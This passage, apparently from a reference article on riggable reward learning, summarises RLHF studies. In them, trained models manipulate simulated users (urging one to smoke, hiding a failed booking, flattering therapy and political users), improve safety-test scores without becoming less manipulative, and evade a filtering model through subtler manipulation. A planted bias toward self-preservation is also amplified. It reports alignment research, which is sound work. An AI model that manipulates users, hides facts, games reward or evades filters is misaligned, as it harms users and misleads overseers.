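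Of the four settings, only the one in which the model persuades a user to smoke clearly resembles riggable learning. That user rates later replies by a different standard, much as Bob does after his conversion. The failed booking is closer to the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, because the model hides a fact but does not change the user's values. In the therapy and political conversations, the users already wanted agreement. The model learned what they would reward and supplied it, which is gaming a bad measure of their interests.

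Training selected these behaviours by repeatedly sampling replies at random and keeping the ones users liked. When the researchers gave the trained models a private scratchpad, some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation. More often, the models wrote distorted justifications for whatever training had rewarded, which isn't good evidence of a plan to influence feedback.

The experiments tested different kinds of safeguards from those in this theory. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce manipulative behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another language model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Decoupled approval, in which people rate an action the agent didn't take, would probably not have helped the therapy users, because they would approve of the same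 bad advice even if it were only suggested. A short horizon didn't protect them either, since each of their conversations was only one reply long.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the smoking set-up unrealistic. They argue that a few real users probably do give feedback of this kind, and that the 2% result shows a few could be enough.

### A model that shapes its own reward

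In ordinary RLHF, people usually compare answers from the model being trained. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee show how this lets a model's habits enter the reward function. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you": helpful ones that kept mentioning "AI", and poor or harmful ones that didn't.

GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by quality. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the good answers were the ones that contained the keyword, so in 41% of the resulting comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in 0.12%. For twenty human annotators, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

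A reward model trained on these comparisons gave a higher reward to the answer with "AI" in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. Training the language model on that reward raised the share of its answers that contained the keyword from 19% to 100%. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the method also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

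This fits the definition of riggable learning well. With the same judges and standards, a model that ties "AI" to its good answers leads to a different expected reward function from one that doesn't. To check that the reward function had shifted, Hahm and colleagues used it to train two other models that didn't tie the keyword to good answers. Those models' use of the keyword rose from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15%, much less than in the original model.

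Most of the rest doesn't depend on rigging. Hahm and colleagues also scored the original model's answers with four outside reward models that it had not helped train. These gave higher scores to answers without the keyword, yet the bias still grew as the researchers drew more answers and kept the best. The experiment didn't test any design in this reference, but an outside reward model comes close to an uninfluenceable one, since nothing the model writes can change it. It failed to stop the bias because every good answer available contained the keyword.

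In a version without the "can you" trigger, the model mentioned "AI" in 45% of its answers. A selector that always picked such an answer when one was available would do so 70% of the time with two answers to choose from and 91% with four. The measured rates were 65% with two answers, 82% with four and 97% with sixteen.

Nothing in the experiment required the model to plan. The researchers introduced the link between quality and bias themselves, and RLHF amplified it. Even a slight advantage in quality was enough to cause the amplification, which stopped when the link was broken. Decoupled approval would be unlikely to help, because the answers people rate would still come from the same model.

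The remedies they tested involved a trade-off between suppressing the bias and improving quality. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but the language model's quality improved much less. With a third, the keyword reached 100% of answers. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly.

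Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link. Reward models can pick up irrelevant patterns from their data without anyone planting them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers that isolated particular biases, and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. The study traces such errors to artefacts in the training data. This would be a case of rigging if a model in training had put the artefacts there, but the study doesn't show that.
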